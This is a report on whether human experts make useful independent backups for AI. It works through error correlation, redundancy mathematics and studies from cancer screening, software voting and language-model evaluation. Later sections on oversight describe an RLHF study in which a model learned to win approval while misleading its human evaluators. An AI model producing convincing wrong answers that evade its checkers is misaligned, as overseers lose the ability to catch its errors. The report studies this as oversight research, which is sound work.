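# Human Experts as an Independent Check on AI Errors

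## What is the case for keeping people as a backup for AI?

A human backup for an AI system is a person who takes over from it or overrules it when it fails. One argument for keeping such people is that they make mistakes on different cases than the AI does, so each can catch some of what the other misses. In breast cancer screening, for example, a radiologist and a cancer-detection program can read the same mammograms and separately judge whether a woman needs further tests.

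Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women at six German screening sites. Two radiologists and a commercial program, Transpara, each assessed every woman's mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the program's output. A panel then reviewed each case that any of the three had flagged. This process found 115 cancers. The program alone found 10 of them, and it missed 13 others that at least one radiologist found. The count excludes cancers that all three missed, so the study does not measure how often the radiologists and the program failed together.

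Engineers call this redundancy. More than one component can do a task, so the whole system need not fail when one of them does. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) separated two benefits of adding a reader. The first comes from repetition, because if lapses of attention are random, a tumour is less likely to be missed twice than once. They call the second diversity. Every person and every algorithm is more likely to make errors on some kinds of case, so two readers with different weaknesses can each catch what the other misses.

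The German results show some sign that the program and radiologists miss different kinds of cancer. Four of the 13 cancers that the program missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, while all nine invasive cancers that only the program found were of a slower-growing type. These numbers are small, though, and across all 40 invasive cancers outside the slower-growing type, the program found 35 and the average radiologist found 36.

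### Independent errors and shared ones

Two judges' errors are independent if knowing that one is wrong on a case gives no clue whether the other is too. This is the usual benchmark for a pair of judges, but real pairs tend to fall short of it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, studied 454 women in Seoul who had survived cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Doctors had also found tumours by ultrasound, MRI and other means, so one can count the cancers that both the radiologists and a detection program missed on the mammogram. The program missed 183 and the radiologists missed 211. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 85 of the same cancers (183 × 211 ÷ 454), but they both missed 145.

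A joint error is a case that both the human and the AI get wrong. An excess of joint errors suggests common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several components fail together. One common cause here is probably that some tumours hardly show on a mammogram, so both human and software readers are likely to miss them.

The error correlation, φ, puts the overlap on a scale. If $p_H$ is the share of cases on which the human errs, $p_A$ the share on which the AI errs, and $p_{HA}$ the share on which both do, then

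$$\varphi = \frac{p_{HA} - p_H\,p_A}{\sqrt{p_H(1-p_H)\,p_A(1-p_A)}}$$

The top line is the gap between the joint errors that occur and those that independence would produce. So φ is 0 when errors are independent and positive when the two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. For the Seoul cancers it comes to about 0.54. (That covers missed cancers only, and leaves out false alarms.)

Uncorrelated errors are therefore an ideal, but the case for human backup depends only on the claim that a person's errors are less correlated with an AI's than a second AI's would be. A second AI is the obvious alternative to a person, and often the cheaper one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans in the output of AI systems. It found a φ of 0.41 between people and AI models, against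 0.60 between two models from different companies. The human answers came from votes among groups of three online workers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about trained experts.

Complementarity is a stricter condition than a low φ, because it requires a human and an AI together to do better than either does alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) writes this as $L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}$, where $L_{HAI}$, $L_H$ and $L_{AI}$ measure the error of the team, the human and the AI over a set of cases. If one counts only cancers found, a single radiologist plus the program would have passed this test in Germany, finding 111 of the 115, against 102 for the program alone and an average of 88 for a radiologist alone. Two radiologists found 105, although the difference between 105 and 111 could be chance. But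 screening must also avoid flagging people without cancer, and the radiologist and program together would have sent 1,848 cases to the panel, against 1,223 for the program alone.

### Standby, second reader and checker

People serve as backups in at least three ways, and it matters which one a designer or lawmaker has in mind.

A standby leaves the work to the machine and takes over when it fails, as an airline pilot does when the autopilot cuts out. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this a resilience role in *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study of why lawmakers put people into automated processes. If the failure is obvious, a standby can help even if they make the same kinds of errors as the machine. But they must be able to do the job, and whatever stopped the machine must not also stop them. The second condition can fail unexpectedly. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island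 nuclear plant, a pressure-release valve stuck open and its indicator light also failed. The operators reacted within seconds but took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open valve (Scharre, 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*).

A second reader judges every case separately, as the German radiologists did. This judgement is unaided, meaning that the person doesn't see the AI's output on the case beforehand. A second reader is useful only if their errors differ from the AI's, because one who erred on exactly the same cases would add nothing, however accurate both were.

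A checker looks at the AI's output and approves or corrects it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person had reviewed them, and 44% were wrong when someone had. The gap suggests that reviewers caught many of the errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate for a reviewed process. A checker's errors also have to differ from the AI's, which is difficult because the checker starts from the AI's answer and is therefore prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking.

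The same person can fail as a checker and still succeed as a standby. Scharre, a defence analyst, describes how American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war of 2003. People were in the loop both times but did not prevent the shots, partly, he says, because of "unwarranted trust" in the automation. Afterwards, they regained control and stopped the system from firing on more aircraft.

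Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons to keep a person in an automated process, including having someone to hold accountable, respecting the dignity of the people a decision affects, and protecting jobs. These three don't depend on the person catching errors, so they could hold even if the argument from different errors failed.

### From reliability engineering to AI oversight

The idea that people and machines have different strengths is older than the idea that they make different errors. In 1951 Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed in two columns what humans and machines each excel at. Crootof and colleagues object that policymakers still reason from such lists. They argue that a person and a machine together form a new system with its own failures, and that adding up the strengths of the parts does not predict how it will behave. Forecasting research provided an early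 test of combining the two. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) cite work from the 1990s by Sanders and Ritzman, who found that statistical forecasts could improve when combined with the predictions of someone who knew the context.

The argument in its present form comes from reliability engineering. Engineers had long worried that redundant parts might share a weakness, and by the 1990s Littlewood and others were modelling how much diversity between components protects against common-cause failure. Strigini and colleagues applied this approach to a radiologist and a detection program, modelling the reliability of the two as parts of one redundant system. They acknowledged that engineers had modelled people and machines together before, but they considered their attention to whether the two fail on the same cases novel, and they knew of no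 earlier case study of this kind.

Scharre made a related point in 2016 about weapons that choose their own targets. He worried that a fleet of identical weapons could make the same mistake everywhere at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. "Human diversity and heterogeneity," he wrote, "poses an inherent resilience against mass failures." He compared the human operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading in a falling stock market, because a person who must approve each shot can stop an error before it is repeated many times.

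This argument is partly persuasive, but it relies on how people generally behave and has no measurements to support it. It also concerns differences among people rather than differences between people and an AI. A thousand soldiers may vary a great deal, yet a decoy that fools the targeting software might still fool most of them.

In later research on complementarity, Hemmer and colleagues name two sources of the differences between people and AI. Sometimes the two have different information. A radiologist, for instance, can talk to the patient or open the medical record, while the program has only the image. Sometimes they have the same information but process it differently, because people draw on a lifetime's knowledge of the world and a model relies on patterns in its training data. Either difference may be temporary. For example, the radiologist loses the advantage of seeing the medical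 record once the program can read it too.

In AI oversight, Shi and colleagues start from the hope that if people and models misjudge different outputs, their combined judgement could catch more harmful behaviour than either alone. Lawmakers have been acting on the general idea of human backup. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes human-in-the-loop clauses as a significant new trend in American bills, and a 2026 Washington law will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. On weapons, ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, but it concedes that automation bias is strongest in the conditions that make autonomy useful.

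### Five premises

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems fail, and they often fail together.
2. People fail on different cases, or at least their failures overlap less with an AI's than another AI's would.
3. People are competent enough on the cases where the AI is wrong.
4. Someone can tell when to believe the person and when to believe the AI.
5. All this lasts as people work with AI.

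The argument fails if any of these premises is false, so each needs its own test. The first premise alone is a reason to have some backup and to doubt that another copy of the same model would be adequate, but it is not a reason to prefer a human backup.

The next three premises are separate, as a simple example shows. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, and the backup is a coin toss. The coin's errors are perfectly independent of the AI's. Its correction rate, the share of the AI's errors on which the backup is right, is 50%. The pair's oracle accuracy, the accuracy if a perfect selector always picked whichever judge was right, is 95%, five points above the AI alone. Yet the coin is worthless as a backup, because it disagrees with the AI on half of all questions and is right in only one in ten of those disagreements. Anyone who believed the coin whenever it disagreed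 would do far worse than by ignoring it.

To serve as a backup, a human expert has to do much better than a coin flip on the cases the AI gets wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show whether the expert can, because those cases may be hard for everyone. Crootof and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green, who raises a similar concern that oversight often relies on people to monitor systems built to outperform them.

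A competent backup is of little use if nobody knows when to listen to it. Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementarity is a score calculated once the right answers are known, so a decision-maker cannot use it to choose whom to believe at the time. In breast screening, further imaging and a biopsy can settle most disputes. When the program was added to the two German radiologists, 10 more cancers were found, but the panel had 861 more cases to review and 149 more women were called back. Many other decisions have no equivalent of a biopsy, or no time for one.

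The comparison with engineering is weakest at the fifth premise. A person may become less watchful because the AI is reliable, whereas a spare pump is unaffected by the main pump's reliability. In 2003, Strigini and colleagues noted that readers might grow complacent about a program's prompts or, more hopefully, get better at noticing its failures. Two other kinds of damage could remain after the AI is removed. One is inherited error, in which a person goes on making the AI's systematic errors. The other is deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability through disuse. These need not occur together. Someone who has lost the skill may make mistakes quite unlike the AI's and still be no use as a backup.

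## How much does a second judge add when errors are partly shared?

How much a second judge adds depends on the joint error rate, the share of cases that both judges get wrong. Rearranging the definition of φ gives

$$p_{HA} = p_H\,p_A + \varphi\sqrt{p_H(1-p_H)\,p_A(1-p_A)}$$

where the first term is the rate for independent errors and the second, the covariance, is what overlap adds.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of cases and a person on 20%. The product of these rates is 1% and the square-root term is about 0.087, so even a modest φ adds a lot to the joint error. The table assumes yes-or-no questions, so when the two disagree, exactly one is wrong.

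| φ | Both wrong | Correction rate | Oracle accuracy | Person right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80% | 99.0% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 45% | 97.3% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 4.5% | 10% | 95.5% | 3% |

The person is right on 80% of all cases in every row, but corrects most of the AI's errors in the first row and few in the last. Shi and colleagues warn of the same problem when people see AI advice. People's overall accuracy can stay the same while they do better on cases the AI gets right and worse on cases it gets wrong.

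The last column concerns whom to believe when the two disagree. Even with independent errors (φ = 0), the person is wrong in about five of every six disagreements, because they make more mistakes than the AI. Switching to the person's answer therefore does more harm than good unless the chooser is about five times as likely to switch when the person is right as when the person is wrong. The required ratio rises to about 8 at φ = 0.2 and 30 at φ = 0.4.

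φ also has a ceiling when the error rates differ. If every one of the AI's errors were also an error by the person, φ in this example would be only 0.46. A φ of 0.4 is thus close to total overlap here, though it would be moderate for two judges with equal error rates.

Suppose a second AI is also wrong on 5% of cases and has a φ of 0.6 with the first. The two AIs would both be wrong on 3.1% of cases, so the second would correct 38% of the first one's errors, compared with 10% for the person with a φ of 0.4. The φ values are close to those Shi and colleagues measured, but the error rates are invented. The person would need a φ below about 0.24 to correct more errors than the second AI. A lower φ is therefore not enough to make a person the better backup if they are much less accurate.

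### Why judges who never communicate still fail together

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. They hoped the teams' errors would be independent, but *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why they usually are not.

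They imagined a large population of programmers. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose program would fail on it. If one picks two programmers at random and they work separately, the chance that both programs fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is what independence would produce. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins, each with a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence. The coins don't influence each other, but seeing one land tails gives a slight hint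 about which condition applies, and so about how the other will land.

A person and an AI need separate difficulty functions, $h(x)$ and $a(x)$, for the chance that each errs on case $x$. If they judge separately, the joint error rate is

$$p_{HA} = E[h]\,E[a] + \mathrm{Cov}(h,a)$$

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which applies this model to AI systems that write and check software, notes that the covariance cannot be negative if one underlying difficulty makes both more likely to fail. But different things may be difficult for a person and an AI. In the invented example below, a fifth of the cases are hard for the AI. Persons A and B have the same average accuracy, but only A struggles with those cases.

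| | AI's easy cases | AI's hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| AI wrong | 1% | 21% | 5% |
| Person A wrong | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| AI and person A both wrong | 0.1% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| Person B wrong | 22.5% | 10% | 20% |
| AI and person B both wrong | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Within the easy cases and within the hard cases, the errors are independent. Across all cases, person A's errors and the AI's have a φ of about 0.18. Person A corrects 90% of the AI's errors on easy cases, but 84% of the AI's errors are on hard cases, where A does worse, so A corrects 48% overall. Person B corrects 88%, more than the 80% expected under independence, because B's errors covary negatively with the AI's.

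In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods. They showed that diverse methods make simultaneous failure less likely, and can even make it less likely than under independence if the covariance is negative. A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, adds that the covariance probably won't be negative in practice, but that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case even then. A mixed pair fails together with probability $E[ha]$, which can never exceed the average of $E[h^2]$ and $E[a^2]$, the probabilities for the two unmixed pairs.

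This offers limited comfort to someone choosing a backup for an accurate AI, because the average includes a pair of people. In the example, two people like person A would both be wrong on 8% of cases, and two separately drawn AIs on only 0.9%. The AI and person A, at 2.6%, are below the average of those two figures but well above the figure for two AIs. (Real AI models probably share errors in ways that this simple example leaves out.)

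A less accurate judge can be the better backup. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, point out that in theory two worse development processes can produce a more reliable system than two better ones, if their weaknesses differ enough. Suppose person B's error rate on the AI's easy cases rose to 30%. Person B would then be wrong on 26% of all cases, more than person A, but would still correct 87% of the AI's errors. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone could recognise this in a real software project, because engineers seldom know their methods' strengths and weaknesses in enough detail. An employer choosing human reviewers may have the same trouble unless someone has recorded which of the AI's errors each reviewer catches.

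The classic experiment on shared failures supports the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

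Some of the shared failures came from students making the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs.

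Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tested 48 programs from five coding tools and at least 21 underlying models, in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, against an expected 115. The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

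Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and voting easily removes errors that only one member makes. Voting cannot remove a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

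### When the person also sees the machine's output

In the models so far, the judges work separately. Strigini and colleagues considered two ways a radiologist screening for breast cancer might use a program that marks suspicious features on a mammogram.

In their parallel-detection model, the radiologist first reads the films alone and then looks at anything the program marked. A tumour goes unnoticed only if both overlook it. But the radiologist must still decide whether a noticed feature is likely to be cancer, and the program gives no help with that. So the chance of missing a cancer is

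$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{both overlook it}) + P(\text{at least one notices it, but the reader dismisses it})$$

Suppose the reader overlooks 20% of tumours, the program overlooks 5%, and the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.2. Both then overlook the same 2.7% of tumours. If the reader also dismisses 10% of the tumours that either of them noticed, 12.5% of tumours are missed in total, and most of those misses are dismissals that no second judge checks.

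Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to this procedure. A reader may not notice and classify features in two separate steps, and may treat a feature differently because the program marked it. They therefore proposed a sequential model, which places no restriction on how the program affects the reader:

$$P(H_f) = P(H_f \mid M_s)\,P(M_s) + P(H_f \mid M_f)\,P(M_f)$$

$H_f$ means that the human fails, $M_s$ that the machine succeeds, and $M_f$ that the machine fails. The correction rate when the machine fails is $1 - P(H_f \mid M_f)$. An example applies the model to made-up but realistic numbers for women who have cancer.

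| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Machine fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when machine fails | 18% | 90% |

The reader corrects 82% of the machine's failures on easy cases but only 10% on difficult ones. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Making the machine ten times more reliable on easy cases only lowers this to 18.7%, because the reader does almost as well on those cases when the machine fails. The same improvement on the much rarer difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Even with a perfect machine, the reader would still miss 16.6% of cancers unless the reader's behaviour changed too.

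The gap between 40% and 90% on difficult cases has two possible explanations. The machine's failure to mark a tumour may have misled the reader. Or the difficult group may be a mixture of tumours that the machine and the reader both usually find and others that both usually miss, in which case the machine need not have influenced the reader. Strigini and colleagues warn that data of this kind are not enough to distinguish the two explanations without a more detailed analysis. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the reader would have judged the same films unaided.

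### Numerical estimates

Some judgements are numbers, such as a forecast of how many days a patient will stay in hospital. One can then average the human and AI estimates instead of choosing between them. Suppose neither is systematically too high or too low, their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$, and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$. If the human estimate gets a weight of $w$ and the AI's gets $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

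$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_H^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_A^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A$$

At $w = 0$, this is just the AI's own variance. The slope there is $2\sigma_A(\rho\,\sigma_H - \sigma_A)$, so giving the person a little weight reduces the error only if

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}$$

A less accurate person therefore deserves positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the AI's error spread to their own. If the AI's errors have a spread of 5 days and the person's 10, the limit is 0.5. If a better AI has a spread of 2.5 days, the limit falls to 0.25, although the person is as accurate as before. With a correlation of 0.3, switching to the better AI would reduce the weight the person deserves from 11% to none.

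The benefit can be small even below the limit. In the first case, that 11% weight reduces the spread of the error only from 5 days to 4.9. If the errors were independent, the best weight would be 20% and the spread would fall to about 4.5 days.

Above the limit, the formula gives the person a negative weight, which means moving the AI's estimate away from theirs. This can work mathematically because the person's estimate then carries information about the AI's error. But people don't normally use a second opinion this way, and it requires a reliable estimate of the correlation.

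All this assumes that whoever combines the estimates knows how correlated the errors are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies a person who takes AI advice and ignores the correlation. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the person's own error that the advice repeats on average. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the advice helps however weak the AI is. Above one half, weak advice does harm, because the person mistakes a repetition of their own error for fresh evidence. At $\lambda = 0.75$, for example, the AI must supply at least half as much information as the person already has before its advice helps. (Information here means precision, which is one divided by the variance.)

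### How much worse can one partner be?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked a similar question about classification. Their test for complementarity, unlike the one used so far, required a person plus a machine to be more accurate than both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This suits a decision about backup, where the alternative to a person is often a second machine.

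In their model, each judge has an internal score for every possible label, and the pair picks the label that the combined scores favour. With $L$ possible labels, the pair's accuracy is

$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F(x)^{L-1} f(x-r)\,dx, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\,a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Here $f$ is the standard bell curve and $F$ is the area under it up to $x$. The integral is the chance that the true label's score is higher than all $L-1$ others. $a_H$ and $a_M$ measure how strongly the human's and the machine's scores favour the true label. $\sigma$ is the noise in the scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two judges' scores. Accuracy rises with $r$, so one can compare pairs by $r$ alone.

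More correlation lowers the accuracy of a human-machine pair only while $\rho$ is below the smaller of $a_H/a_M$ and $a_M/a_H$, the point at which the weaker judge adds nothing. The same limit applies to numerical estimates, since a judge with a smaller error spread has a proportionally stronger signal.

To test the model, Steyvers and colleagues had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and boats, and ran five image-recognition programs on the same 4,800 images. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. These are correlations between scores that the model infers from answers and confidence ratings, not values of φ. The programs were older image classifiers, and [the overlap with today's language models is a separate question].

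Human-machine pairs often won, sometimes even when the person was less accurate than the machine. But this happened only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. We can calculate the edge of that range by putting into the formula the correlations Steyvers and colleagues used for their prediction, 0.33 between a person and a program and 0.71 between two programs. A person is then a better partner for a program than a second, equally good program only if the person's signal is at least 72% as strong as the program's. If the human and machine scores were uncorrelated, 41% would be enough.

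Information about which judge to trust also made a large difference. On the most distorted images, human-machine pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the method for combining their judgments used only their answers. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the method also used both judges' confidence and their usual mistakes on each category. On the least distorted images, accuracy rose from 89.5% to 93.3%.

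Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, went further and proposed a threshold for the error correlation. Above it, they argue, no method that relies on the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge. For two judges with the same accuracy $a$, their formula for the threshold reduces to

$$\rho^* \approx \frac{a^2}{1-a}$$

At 50% accuracy, this formula gives a threshold of 0.5. But it is an approximation for judges who are close to guessing. Above about 62% accuracy the threshold exceeds 1, the highest possible correlation, and at 80% it is 3.2. Guo and colleagues explain the theorem by saying that two judges with 80% accuracy need a correlation below 0.8. That claim does not follow from their formula, and it conflicts with the model of Steyvers and colleagues, in which two equally accurate judges gain something at any correlation below 1.

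Data from 4,000 human-machine pairs in the same image experiment fit the broader idea that high correlation leaves little to gain. Pairs below the paper's threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while those above it gained 0.3, which could be chance. The pattern is useful, but the exact threshold is not a safe basis for deciding whether to employ a human backup.

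### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Choosing the right weights requires knowing how accurate each judge is and how their errors overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines what happens when the AI's accuracy is unknown. A scientist, for instance, can easily compare a language model's predictions for a hundred experiments with their own, but has to run the experiments to find out which predictions are right.

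If the scientist knew the AI's quality, almost any new information in its predictions would be useful. Byun and Wilder consider a scientist who doesn't know it, and look for a rule for using the AI that is guaranteed to do no worse than ignoring it, for any AI quality within a plausible range. Such a rule exists if the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the scientist's.

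Positive correlation makes the condition stricter. Let $\delta$ be the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, $\gamma$ the highest plausible covariance between the human's and the AI's errors, and $\nu$ the share of the variation in the human's predictions that is noise. For predictions judged by their squared error, a guaranteed improvement is possible only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,\nu$$

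If a quarter of the variation in the scientist's predictions is noise, then $\gamma$ must be less than a quarter of $\delta$. The more accurate the scientist is, the smaller the shared error must be. The problem arises because the two judges can agree either by tracking the truth or by making the same mistake, and someone who cannot check the truth cannot tell which.

Byun and Wilder consider a person deciding whether to use an AI, but the mathematics does not depend on which judge is human. The same condition applies when an organisation that knows its AI's record well and its experts' record poorly decides whether to listen to the experts.

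They then measured the correlation between human errors and those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. It was 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. The second figure probably overstates how similarly people and the model reason, because when an event surprises everyone, all forecasts of it are wrong in the same direction, however they were made. The human forecasts also have an average squared error of 0.514, which is hard to interpret, since answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Recalibrating the forecasts reduced the error to 0.154.

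Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors more different by changing its instructions. Telling it to reason as a contrarian reduced the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.498, but the guaranteed improvement over the recalibrated human forecasts was tiny, from 0.154 to 0.153. On the social science experiments, the same instruction made the correlation negative, at −0.338, which was the only time any instruction did so. The error there fell by about 6% even though the contrarian model was less accurate than the ordinary one, a result that Littlewood and Strigini's argument allows.

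### More than two judges

Adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping if their errors overlap. Suppose $n$ equally accurate judges estimate a number, their errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same error correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. A group of independent judges with the same variance would have

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

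members, which is the effective number of independent judges. Two judges with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 1.4 independent ones, and ten are worth 2.2. However many one adds, the total never exceeds $1/\rho$, which is 2.5 here.

Majority votes can behave even worse. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When the inputs varied in difficulty as much as Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible, it took 17 programs to reach that rate. And if more than half of all the programs one might choose would fail on a particular input, adding voters makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

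These limits are the best mathematical argument for adding a different kind of judge. An unlimited number of equally accurate AIs whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are together worth 1.67 independent judges, and another AI adds nothing. Adding one person who is as accurate as a single AI, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with each AI's, raises this to 1.82 when the person gets a quarter of the weight, which is the best share. But if the person's errors have twice the spread of an AI's, their best weight is negative, so the average is more accurate without them than with any positive weight on their judgment.

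## Do people and AI systems fail on different cases?

People and AI systems learn differently, which is a reason to expect them to make different mistakes. A person has spent years sensing and acting in the world, whereas a language model learns mostly from text and images.

A study of faked photographs shows how this can matter. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people without forensic training and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The pictures were of the kind that people submit in consumer disputes. One fake showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because "nobody would plate it together with normal tomatoes", while all four models confidently called it real. One of them, GPT-5.1, cited the natural look of the textures and lighting. Participants often appealed to intuition or everyday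 experience, such as having seen the same damage when doing laundry, and the models almost never did. (Stated reasons don't always reveal what caused a judgement, for people or for models.)

Most experiments give the human expert and the AI system the same material, so they may understate how much a person could add by using information the system lacks, such as what a patient has told the radiologist.

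### Reasons to expect overlap

Some cases are hard for both people and AI models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the two on 160 problems that involve choosing the most likely explanation for some facts. People were right 78.8% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, but 48.7%, about the same as guessing, on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong. People would therefore have been little use as a check on the problems most models got wrong, despite their respectable average accuracy.

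Language models learn from human writing, including the mistakes in it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives examples from everyday reasoning in which people and models make mistakes on the same problems. In some, changing a single word or the framing changes both people's and models' answers. Learning from human text could explain these similarities, but so could wording that would confuse any reader.

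Human and AI errors also overlap because developers train models to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kinds of answers they like. Raters can only mark down the errors they notice, so training tends to remove those and leave the errors they miss.

Suppose a model makes ten errors in every hundred answers. Five are obvious, and people catch them 90% of the time. The other five are subtle, and people catch them 10% of the time. People then catch half of all the errors. If training removes four of the obvious errors, six remain, and people catch only 23% of them. The number of errors that people miss still falls slightly, from 5 to 4.6 per hundred answers, so a falling correction rate does not always mean that the whole system has become less safe.

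Training for approval could also make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by having people evaluate a model's answers from before and after such training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the training method, but correctness barely improved. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks and from 42.9% to 58.5% in one of two question-answering tests. Training with a different reward produced a model whose wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem.

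The evaluators in that experiment were checking the model's work, so the result raises a concern about checking. It doesn't show that the errors people make unaided have become more like the model's.

### How similar are the errors of two AI systems?

A second AI is the benchmark for a human backup, and the errors of two AI systems often overlap a great deal.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

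These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of φ and don't measure how often two models err together. But they matter for anyone who relies on disagreement as a warning, because two wrong models disagree only if their mistakes differ. If they make the same mistake, they appear to confirm each other.

Pairs of models agreed on more wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after allowing for both factors. Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to make the same error.

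Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty did not explain the trend.

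Goel and colleagues also had language models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy. A second AI may therefore be a poor check on systems that make mistakes similar to its own.

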